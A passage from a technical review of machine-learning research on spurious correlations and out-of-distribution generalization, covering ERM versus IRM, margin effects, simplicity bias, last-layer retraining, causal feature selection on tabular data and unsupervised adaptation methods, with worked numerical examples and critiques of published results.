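Ahuja, Wang and colleagues tested both predictions with colored digits. To make the digit fully informative, they left the labels free of noise and gave each image a random color. In one training environment, they then kept 90% of the images whose color matched the label and 10% of the others. They kept 80% and 20% in the other training environment, and 10% and 90% at test. The table compares errors on these images with errors on the original Colored MNIST, where the color depends on a noisy label and no invariant predictor can get below 25% error.

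| Training images | ERM, fully informative | IRM, fully informative | ERM, original | IRM, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 5,000 | 23.9% | 28.9% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| 30,000 | 9.9% | 11.2% | 69.9% | 49.6% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 9.6% | 72.0% | 32.8% |

More data barely reduced ERM's error on the original images, but cut it from 47% to 8% on the fully informative ones. Neither method was consistently better on the fully informative images. In a third version, where color and label share a hidden cause, IRM's error with 60,000 images was 44.9%, barely better than guessing, and ERM's was 67.6%.

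The later paper by Ahuja and colleagues lists the fully informative digits among the data sets on which both ERM and IRM fail. The table suggests a milder conclusion, that ERM approaches the right predictor but needs a lot of data to reach it. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues also found that ERM learned more slowly than IRM at the same learning rate, and they trained it for 100 passes through the data to make sure it converged.

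Their result may also explain why carefully tuned ERM did about as well as any method designed for new environments in a 2020 survey by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the survey's data sets are close to covariate shift because people labeled the images.

### Geometric skew

ERM's target does not explain why a network with thousands of examples still uses the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) looks for the cause in tasks designed to be as easy as possible. In these tasks, the invariant features determine the label exactly and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, is independent of the invariant features given the label, and enters the model as a separate input.

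Their analysis uses the *margin* of each example, which is its label (+1 or −1) times the model's score. A positive margin means a correct answer. The *maximum-margin classifier* has the smallest sum of squared weights among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier as training continues.

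In the simplest cow-and-camel example, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. If shape and background are each +1 or −1, a weight of 1 on the shape gives every picture a margin of 1. Any weight on the background would lower the margin of some pictures, so the shape's weight would have to grow to compensate. The correlation makes no difference because the classifier depends only on which kinds of picture occur, not how often.

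Real images differ from this example because some are harder than others. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to MNIST digits and to the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and found that larger samples required larger weights. They suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases, though they do not prove it. Cows on sand are rare, so a training set will probably contain few hard ones, and small weights are enough to classify the group. The many cows on grass include harder cases, which need larger weights. This difference in the size of the weights each group needs is called the *geometric skew*.

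For example, let C measure the animal's shape, with positive values for cows and negative values for camels. Suppose the hardest training pictures with the usual background have C = ±0.2, while the few with the unusual background all have |C| ≥ 1. A classifier that uses only the shape needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest pictures a margin of 1. The maximum-margin classifier gives the shape a weight of 1.67 and the background a weight of 0.67, which reduces the sum of squared weights from 25 to 3.2. It classifies every training picture correctly, but it gives a hard cow on sand a score of 1.67 × 0.2 − 0.67 = −0.33 and so labels it "camel".

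Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this happens in every task of their kind. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the pictures with unusual backgrounds, divided by the size needed for all pictures, in both cases using the invariant features alone. If the background is coded as ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_spu ≤ 1/r − 1.

As unusual backgrounds become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1. Reversing the background then changes a margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. If both groups are equally hard to classify, r is 1 and the upper limit is 0.

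They argue that the same geometry explains failures in deeper networks. When they added a line to CIFAR-10 photographs whose color correlated with the class only in training, the test accuracy of a ResNet (a standard image network) fell by at least 10%. In another experiment, they tinted most training pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when every test picture was green. They attribute this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels.

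### Statistical skew

Even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, gradient descent may take too long to reach it. The calculation behind Theorem 5 on the speed gained by compression showed this for a background that matches the shape 90% of the time. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause *statistical skew* and show how it depends on the strength of the correlation.

Suppose a fraction p of backgrounds match the animal. At the start of training all pictures have about the same loss, so the first step changes the background's weight in proportion to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. For p = 0.9, this change is 0.8 times the change in the shape's weight. Later steps move the background's weight back, because the remaining loss comes mostly from mismatched pictures, but these steps are small because the losses are small by then.

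They prove that, in easy tasks without geometric skew, the background's share of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. The upper limit on this share contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of backgrounds that match. This factor is 0 without a correlation, 0.4 when p is 0.6, and 2.2 when p is 0.9. Because t appears inside a logarithm, these modest differences greatly change the training time needed. In the two-weight example, the ratio of the background's weight to the shape's falls to 0.05 after about 50 units of time when p is 0.6, but takes about 6 billion when p is 0.9.

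To test this separately from geometry, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that contradicted it. They duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set, on both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

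The authors also prove that linear models do not rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks if neither skew is present. The proof does not cover deep networks or harder tasks, where the authors expect further causes of failure.

### Large margins and how to control them

Pictures also contain details unrelated to the label, such as the exact arrangement of leaves, that a network can memorize. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that such details make a preference for large margins harmful even when an invariant feature predicts the label perfectly.

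The paper's main example has 300 inputs. One is the label itself, which serves as a perfect invariant feature. Another is a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times larger. The other 298 are random noise. The classifier was linear and had fewer weights than its 1,000 training examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, but its accuracy was below 40% when the correlation reversed. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the spurious feature matched the label and on about 30% of the rest.

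A smaller calculation shows why, using 100 pictures, 10 of them with unusual backgrounds, and 300 noise measurements for each. As a simplification, it treats the noise in different pictures as exactly perpendicular, so the classifier can adjust its score for one picture without affecting the others. Using the shape alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The maximum-margin classifier has a sum of 0.11. The shape contributes 0.11 to its scores and the background 0.69, while memorized noise supplies the rest, including the correction for the 10 unusual pictures. A new picture of a cow on sand has different noise, so the correction is missing and the classifier is right only about 3% of the time.

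Puli and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. If the sample is large, examples that contradict the spurious feature are rare enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature is large enough, then the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the invariant one. Its accuracy on new examples that contradict the spurious feature is then at most 50%. The last condition is important because the classifier can use a large feature with only a small weight. Puli and colleagues justify this condition with evidence that networks usually learn such features first.

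The proposed remedy is to aim for equal margins instead of large ones. A predictor that uses a perfect invariant feature can give every example the same margin, whereas one that relies on the background has larger margins for cows on grass than for cows on sand. In the linear example, if there are more examples than input dimensions, the only classifier with equal margins puts all its weight on the invariant feature.

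They call their method *margin control*. It replaces cross-entropy with a loss that falls as the margin grows to a certain size and then rises again. One version evaluates cross-entropy on a damped margin,

m(1 − σ(m/T)),

where m is the original margin, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and T sets the scale. The damped margin peaks at 0.278T, when m is about 1.28T, so further confidence increases the loss. (The paper gives 0.278T as the best value of m itself, but that is its value after damping.) Another version reflects margins above a threshold back below it. The other two add a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy, either λ·ln(1 + f²) or λ·f², where f is the score.

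The last penalty, which other researchers had proposed earlier as *spectral decoupling*, is almost the same as the one in IB-ERM. The two are identical when scores average zero, because the variance of the scores is then the average of f². In the two-weight example, the variance penalty also worked by giving matched and mismatched pictures equal margins. So when IB-ERM beats ERM in practice, the improvement could come from either compression or margin control.

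Puli and colleagues tested margin control on three standard data sets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, which correlates with gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The researchers tuned each method using validation data that identified the groups for the first three columns, and using only class labels for the last three. "Just Train Twice" trains one model to find difficult examples and a second that gives them more weight.

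| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, no group labels | CivilComments, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 75.2% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Damped margin | 78.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.6% |
| Penalty on f² | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

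All four versions of margin control beat ERM on all three data sets in both settings. The results without group labels are more impressive, because in practice people may not know which spurious features to look for. As with the ten-color digits, ordinary validation accuracy was a reasonable guide to tuning.

The evidence has weaknesses. Each number is an average of only two training runs. ERM's accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the authors suggest that large values of both already limit margins. Other papers report stronger results for competing methods. For example, the table lists Just Train Twice at 71.7% on Waterbirds, but the published figure is 86.7%, which is higher than the result for any version of margin control.

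The theory is less decisive for large networks. When a model has more weights than examples, many classifiers give equal margins, some by memorizing noise. Puli and colleagues used weight decay to choose among these classifiers, which worked in their experiments but has not been proven to work. They also leave open what happens when labels are noisy.

### Simplicity bias

Margins cannot be the whole explanation, because deep networks sometimes rely on features that give them small margins. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, while separating classes that alternate in five bands takes four.

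In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which was enough to determine the label. They then tested which features the networks used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, whereas shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded ones and classified every example correctly. A classifier that combined all the features would have had a much larger margin, so these networks were not maximizing margins over everything in the data.

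Another of their experiments bears more directly on fully informative features. They added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each banded feature still predicted all of them. If the simple feature is spurious and the banded ones are invariant, the invariant features are fully informative and ERM has the right target. But the networks relied only on the simple feature. They reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new data from the training distribution, although 100% was possible. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not fix this.

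Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why networks fail to learn the more predictive feature later. In their example both features are equally simple, yet the classifier relies more on the spurious one. A preference for large margins can therefore explain why a network favors one linear feature over another, while simplicity bias can explain why it favors a linear feature over a complicated one. Both may apply to photographs, since a background color is simpler to recognize than an animal and covers more pixels.

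It is hard to say how common extreme simplicity bias is, because nobody has a standard list of the features in a photograph. Earlier evidence came from partly artificial data for this reason, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. For example, one of Shah and colleagues' data sets stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Networks trained on it used only the digit, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

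### Retraining only the last layer

A network may learn to recognize a feature without using it in its answers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished this from a failure to learn the feature by looking at the last layer, which combines the features computed by the rest of the network into an answer.

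They trained ResNets on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on both ordinary pictures and pictures with plain gray backgrounds. When 95% of training backgrounds matched the bird, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary pictures and 93.7% on gray ones. When all of them matched, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on gray backgrounds scored 95.5% on gray pictures. The networks had therefore learned to recognize the birds almost as well as if the backgrounds had never misled them, but their last layer gave the backgrounds too much weight.

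*Deep feature reweighting* therefore replaces only the last layer of the trained network, fitting the new layer on a small data set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. The table includes MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In this data set, words such as "never" correlate with contradiction.

| Data | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer |
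|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results roughly match those of the best methods of the time, including one that used group labels for all the training data. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by up to 5 points. With unlimited data, ignoring a spurious feature should not reduce accuracy if the invariant features are fully informative, so the drop means either that the invariant features are not fully informative or that the network recognizes them imperfectly.

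The networks for Waterbirds had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the relevant features before training on the misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. With a spurious correlation of 95% or 99%, a new last layer could recover the complex feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. With a correlation of 100%, a new last layer could still recover the complex feature when it was another digit or a picture of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

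Retraining only the last layer also has limits in larger classifiers. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, and a standard one classified them by shape in only 21% of cases where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images without reliable texture raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

Kirichenko and colleagues support their view by citing later work by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which found that the features ordinary training learns are highly competitive with those from specialized methods. All of this evidence comes from networks such as ResNet-50 and BERT, which are tiny by current standards. The 2026 comparison of 194 image-and-text models by Sarridis and colleagues does not show whether their view holds for newer models. It measured worst-group accuracy, which can be low either because a model has not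 learned the invariant features or because it gives them too little weight.

### When two features predict equally well

All these corrections face the same objection. Suppose every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand. Shape and background then predict the label equally well, and the data would look the same if the background determined the label and the shape was only correlated with it. A training method that correctly selects shape when shape determines the label will also select it, wrongly, when background does. Training always has some bias that favors one feature over the other, but nothing in the data shows that the favored feature is the right one.

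Margin control has the same limitation when the background always matches the animal. A classifier can then give every picture the same margin by using either feature alone, so the proof that equal margins single out the invariant feature no longer works. Puli and colleagues claim only that their method steers models away from *imperfect* spurious features.

Defenders of ordinary training can reply that exact ties are uncommon. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background. Each of these is evidence against relying on the background, and a model that still does so has to memorize the exceptions. Memorizing them does not raise the cross-entropy on the training data, but it does raise it on validation data, because memorized noise does not help with new pictures. In such cases the data favor the invariant feature, and a better training bias can help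 the model use it.

The reply is weaker for exact ties. The Waterbirds networks trained without mismatched backgrounds still learned features that identify the birds, and a new last layer could use them. But fitting that layer takes pictures with mismatched backgrounds, and someone has to decide, from information outside the original training data, that the background is the feature to balance. Even retraining the last layer this way was not enough for the stacked images of digits and vehicles, because a network trained on perfectly matched pairs had not learned the vehicles well enough for the new layer to use them.

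## The view that spurious features carry information worth using

Correcting the biases of ordinary training makes sense if the ideal predictor ignores the background. Other researchers argue that in many tasks it should use inputs like the background, because they contain information about the label that the invariant features lack.

The case for using spurious features is strongest when the label is an outcome in the world, such as a person's income, illness or failure to repay a loan, rather than an annotator's description of a picture. The spurious features S can add at most H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the invariant features C are known. For a clear photograph of a cow, that is close to zero. For a bank that knows a borrower's age, education and debts, it is large, because default also depends on layoffs, divorces and illnesses that aren't on the application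 form. Other columns in the bank's data may reflect these hidden causes, as a drop in card spending does, or may result from the borrower's financial trouble. In a table with dozens of columns, at least one probably adds information beyond C.

Suppose that 10% of people with certain risk factors have an illness, and that a clinic's records mention a fever for 80% of those who are ill and 10% of those who aren't. A recorded fever raises the probability of illness from 10% to 47%. On average, knowing whether a fever was recorded provides 0.16 bits of information about the illness beyond the risk factors, which is about a third of the remaining uncertainty. The fever record is a spurious feature if other clinics take temperatures less often, because its relationship to the illness then varies between clinics.

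The fever record does not improve yes-or-no accuracy in this example. Even people with a fever are slightly more likely to be healthy than ill, so the best guess is "healthy" for everyone, which is right 90% of the time. Comparing accuracy would therefore not reveal the information in the record.

### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared feature sets on 16 classification tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables of personal information from several environments, and they held out some environments for testing. In the diabetes task, for example, the environments were racial groups.

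They used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome could hardly affect it. For diabetes, these were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also included those whose influence is uncertain or could run both ways, such as obesity and diet. In five tasks, they also identified "anti-causal" features, which are probably effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes.

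The main comparison involved about 42,000 models, including boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) and neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones, within the margin of error. In 7 tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between environments than that of models with only causal features. The drop was smaller with only causal features in just one task, predicting hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

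IRM, IB-IRM and three other methods designed to find causal or invariant relations all failed to improve on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features. The comparison covered the eight tasks with enough training environments to run these methods.

If the label were independent of all the other features given the causal ones, no predictor could beat the best causal predictor within the same environment. A clear advantage there is therefore evidence that the other features add information. By Pinsker's inequality, if they raise the best possible accuracy on a yes-or-no label by Δ, they add at least

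2Δ²/ln 2 bits.

An accuracy increase of 4 percentage points implies at least 0.005 bits of added information, and an increase of 10 points implies at least 0.03. The true amount can be much larger. When the background copied the label in the earlier example, accuracy rose by 15 points, which guarantees only 0.06 bits, but the background added 0.41. Accuracy is an especially crude measure when one answer is much more common. On the diabetes task, the accuracies of all the feature sets in the training environments were within one percentage point of each other, even including a predictor that ignored the input.

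The anti-causal features provide the most direct evidence that effects of the outcome add information. Used alone, they did not predict significantly better than a constant answer in the training environments of any of the five tasks. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five. This can happen because a feature may change the best guess only when another feature has made the possible outcomes almost equally likely.

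### Which features were really causal?

These comparisons don't measure I(Y;S|C), because the features left out of the causal set were not all spurious. Some may have been causes that Nastl and Hardt were too cautious to include, and others may have been stable effects of the label. Both belong in C if their relation to the label does not change. For hospital mortality, the causal set contained 5 of 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt describe their sets as approximations and warn that hidden causes may affect both the features and the outcome.

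In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the data sets in which predictors using only causal features did worst compared with predictors using all features. Several supposedly causal features were among those whose relation to the label changed most. They included place of birth and race in the income task, and age in the task of predicting public health insurance coverage. For many non-causal features, the relation to the label hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either features were wrongly classified as causal or non-causal, or hidden confounders were present. In both cases, a model with all the features would have had more stable information than one with only the causal features.

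This objection is strong, but changes in how individual features relate to the label aren't enough to decide it, because what matters is whether the label has a stable relation to all its causes together. For example, the relation between age and insurance can change because people of the same age have different incomes in different places, even if the relation between insurance and the full set of its causes stays fixed.

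Nastl and Hardt checked for mistakes in their classification by removing causal features one at a time, adding single features to the arguably causal set, and testing 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Almost none of these subsets clearly beat the full set in new environments. The exceptions came from a task that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly, where models did better without the feature that records which skill the question tested. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support causal predictors. These checks suggest that a single misclassified feature is unlikely to explain the results, but 500 subsets are a very small fraction of those possible when a task has thousands of features.

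Nastl and Hardt also suggest that the environments might be reweighted versions of one another. If the weights depend only on the inputs, this is covariate shift. Dropping features would then lose information that a model could safely use in any of these environments.

### Hidden confounding in the same tables

As in the earlier example of poor light, a hidden cause U of both the inputs and the label can also make the relation between the observed causes and the label unstable. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) bases its analysis on the formula

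P(Y|X) = Σ_u P(u|X) P(Y|X,u).

If P(Y|X) changes with the frequency of U for every useful set of observed features X, the data contain no invariant features, so it makes no sense to ask whether invariant features are fully informative.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that such shifts are common and account for Nastl and Hardt's results. They studied eight of the same tasks and estimated how much information the environment E carries about the inputs, the label, the inputs given the label, and the label given the inputs. All four quantities were significantly above zero in every task, which they interpret as a sign of hidden confounding.

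The last quantity, I(Y;E|X), measures how much the relation between inputs and label differs across environments, and most of its reported values cannot be right. They are close to 2 for seven of the eight tasks, but a yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so nothing can provide more than 1 bit of information about it. The numbers are also inconsistent with one another, because the chain rule for mutual information requires

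I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E).

For the income task, the right-hand side is 0.075 + 0.168 − 0.147, or 0.096, but the reported value is 2.059. The same calculation gives values between 0.02 and 0.42 for the eight tasks. If the other three estimates are accurate, these values would still indicate some change in P(Y|X), but much less than the paper reports.

Such changes can also have causes other than hidden confounding. All four quantities can be positive without it if environments differ in how common the label's causes are and in how people record the label's effects. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders for several of the data sets. One plausible suggestion is state economic policy, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but such suggestions do not show how strong the confounding is.

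They also compared models trained on the three sets of features that Nastl and Hardt defined. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Each model's result is an average over five random hyperparameter settings, so the models were not carefully tuned. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, and REx penalizes differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Training environments: causal | Arguably causal | All | New environments: causal | Arguably causal | All |
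|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| REx | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For boosted trees, the arguably causal features improved accuracy in new environments by 6.8 points, and the remaining features added only 0.3. For three of the five methods, adding the remaining features slightly reduced that accuracy. Most of the benefit of a larger feature set therefore came from features that may well be causes of the outcome, so these results only weakly support the claim that clearly non-causal features help.

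The clearest evidence for that claim comes from artificial data in which the hidden cause is known. Reddy and colleagues let this cause, U, affect an input X, the label Y and some additional features, and varied the average of U between environments. Y rose with X within each environment but fell with X in the pooled data, so a regression on X alone got the direction of the effect wrong. Adding features that reflected U reduced the error and made the relation between inputs and label more stable. These non-causal features provided information about the label and also helped the model account for the change in U between environments.

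Their more general theorem is doubtful. It implies that, under hidden confounding, the inputs carry as much information about the label in pooled data as they do on average within each environment. But suppose cows make up 90% of the animals in one country and 10% in another, and shape almost determines the label. Shape then carries nearly 1 bit of information about the label in the pooled data, but only about 0.47 bits within each country. A weak hidden cause of both shape and label would hardly change these numbers. The theorem therefore cannot show that learning separate relations for each environment is always best, although it may work well on some data.

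### Adapting a spurious feature to a new environment

If a spurious feature carries a lot of information, the safest way to use it is to relearn its relationship to the label in each new environment. This is simple with enough labeled examples from that environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do it without labeled examples, by using an invariant predictor's outputs in place of the missing labels.

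Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first learns a predictor from C in the training environments and calibrates it. In the new environment, this predictor gives every unlabeled example a probability, which serves as a *pseudo-label*. A second classifier then learns to predict the pseudo-labels from S alone. It must not use C, because it could then reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly by copying the first predictor, without learning anything from S.

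The pseudo-labels contain mistakes, but one can correct for them if C and S are independent given the label within each environment. Eastwood and colleagues call such features *complementary*. Let Ŷ be a pseudo-label drawn at random with the probability that the invariant predictor gives, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be its accuracy on examples whose true label is 0 and 1. Then

P(Y=1|S) = [P(Ŷ=1|S) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

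The invariant predictor's probabilities are enough to estimate ε₀ and ε₁, so this step needs no labels either. But C must carry some information about the label, because otherwise ε₀ + ε₁ equals 1 and the formula divides by zero.

With logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the two predictions combine as follows:

logit P(Y=1|C,S) = logit P(Y=1|C) + logit P(Y=1|S) − logit P(Y=1).

The last term prevents the overall frequency of the label from counting twice.

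Consider the earlier example in which the shape matches the label 75% of the time and the background copies the label with errors. In a new environment, the background is wrong 90% of the time, so a picture with grass has only a 10% chance of having the label "cow". The pseudo-labels are right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among pictures with grass, they say "cow" 40% of the time, and the correction gives

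(0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.10,

which is the right answer. For a cow-shaped animal on grass, combining 75% from the shape with 10% from the background gives 25%. For one on sand, the result is 96%. The adapted predictor is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the shape alone and 10% for a predictor that still uses the background as it did in training.

The correction also makes any error in the average pseudo-label four times as large, because it divides by 0.25. With 1,000 unlabeled pictures of grass and a perfectly calibrated invariant predictor, the corrected probability has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 if the true labels were available. A poorly calibrated predictor would add an error that more pictures could not remove.

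### When the adaptation fails

Complementarity is essential to the guarantee. Eastwood and colleagues give an example in which C and S are independent fair coin flips, and the label follows one of two rules. It is 1 either only when both are 1, or only when C is 1 and S is 0. Under both rules, the label is 1 half the time when C is 1 and never when C is 0, and the unlabeled data look the same. But when C is 1, the two rules give opposite labels for the same value of S, so no method could tell which rule is right from C and unlabeled data alone.

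The method can also fail when the invariant features are fully informative and labels are noisy. Suppose 25% of labels differ from the shape, and the background copies the *shape* with a 10% error rate. The pseudo-label is then "cow" for 70% of pictures with grass, which is already the correct probability. The correction assumes that the background is unrelated to the mistakes in the pseudo-labels and changes this to (0.70 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25, or 130%. The algorithm cuts impossible values to 100%, so the combined predictor follows the background and ignores the shape. Its accuracy is 70%, compared with 75% for the shape alone.

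During training, Stable Feature Boosting penalizes extracting features that, like the background here, are not independent of the shape given the label. If the penalty works, the background would not reach the adaptation step. Noise-free labels also avoid the problem, because the invariant predictor is then always right and the combination rule gives its answers all the weight.

The method recovered most of the available information from spurious features in experiments where the correlation was artificial. On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 27.9%, IRM 69.7% and the method's invariant predictor 70.6%. Adaptation raised the invariant predictor's score to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labeled data from the test environment. Color is assigned based on the label in this data set, so complementarity holds by construction. The researchers also used labeled data from the test environment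 to choose the invariant model, which would not be possible in a real application.

Part of the improvement came simply from using pseudo-labels. When the color disagreed with the label 90% of the time, ordinary pseudo-labeling of all the layers of an IRM network reached 87.2%, compared with 88.7% for the new method. When the color was uninformative, ordinary pseudo-labeling fell to 63.5%, while the new method stayed at 69.2%, close to IRM's 69.9%. This robustness is useful because nobody knows in advance how informative the color will be.

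The method also improved accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on one artificial data set that violates complementarity. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment or that a less strict condition may be enough. On PACS, which contains pictures in different styles, adaptation improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points in each style. On Camelyon17, a collection of medical images from several hospitals, the method scored 90.3%, against 90.2% for both ERM and IRM. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the method can be expected to help only when requiring stability has some benefit, and on Camelyon17 requiring stability had none.

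### Lost information and lost accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature carries no additional information. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) prove this for noiseless linear regression with more weights than training examples. In this setting, the other features determine the target exactly, so I(Y;S|C) is zero.

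A small example shows how this can happen. Let the target be Y = C₁ + C₂, and let the spurious feature be S = C₁ + ½C₂. Suppose C₂ is usually zero and is zero in every training example. A model that uses only C₁ and C₂ can't learn the weight on C₂. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training data. That solution gives C₁ a weight of 1 and C₂ a weight of 0. If the model can also use S, the solution gives C₁ and S a weight of ½ each.

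Suppose a new example has C₁ = C₂ = 1, so the target is 2. The model without S predicts 1. The model with S predicts ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.25, which is closer because S contains some information about C₂, which the model had not learned to use directly because of missing training data. But in another environment where S = C₁ − ½C₂, the model with S predicts 0.75, which is further from the target than the other model's prediction.

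Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when each value of the target occurs equally often with each value of the feature, so balancing the data does not prevent the problem. Removing the feature can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. Their experiments on toxic comments and CelebA photographs show that these results extend to nonlinear models.

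Khani and Liang propose *robust self-training* as a remedy. One model uses the spurious feature to label additional data, and a second model learns from these labels without using the feature. In the example above, the second model could learn from a prediction of 1.25 that C₂ should have a positive weight. It would then keep the improvement when the meaning of S changed. They report that this approach removes spurious features without reducing overall accuracy.

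Log loss makes it possible to separate lost information from the effects of limited data. The average log loss of a trained model is the uncertainty that its inputs leave about the label, plus an excess D that arises because the model has not learned the ideal probabilities. Removing S therefore raises log loss by

I(Y;S|C) + D_C − D_CS,

where D_C is the excess for a model trained on C alone and D_CS the excess for one trained on both. The first term is the information lost, and no amount of training data can recover it from C. The difference between the other two terms depends on the sample, the model and the training method. With enough data and a flexible model, both approach zero.

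This difference can also favor removal. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) studied regression on artificial tables in which the researchers knew the target's Markov blanket. Using only the features in the blanket often improved predictions substantially, especially when many features were irrelevant. The discarded features added no information beyond the blanket, so the improvement came entirely from easier learning. But when causal discovery algorithms estimated the blanket from data, the features they selected rarely did better than the full set.

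Removing a feature can reduce accuracy for at least two reasons, and training on more data helps to distinguish them. If the drop disappears as the sample grows, the remaining features probably contained the information, but the model had not learned to use it from the smaller sample. A drop that stays about the same suggests that the removed feature carried information the others lacked, provided the model is flexible enough to make full use of the remaining features.

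## Do labels given by people depend only on invariant features?

No table fully records the causes of an outcome such as illness or default, so spurious features can add information. They should be less able to do so for a label that a person gives to a picture, because the person can usually see everything needed to choose it. Ahuja and colleagues claim that most data sets labeled by people have fully informative invariant features, but they do not measure this, and they assume it for the camera-trap and COCO photographs.

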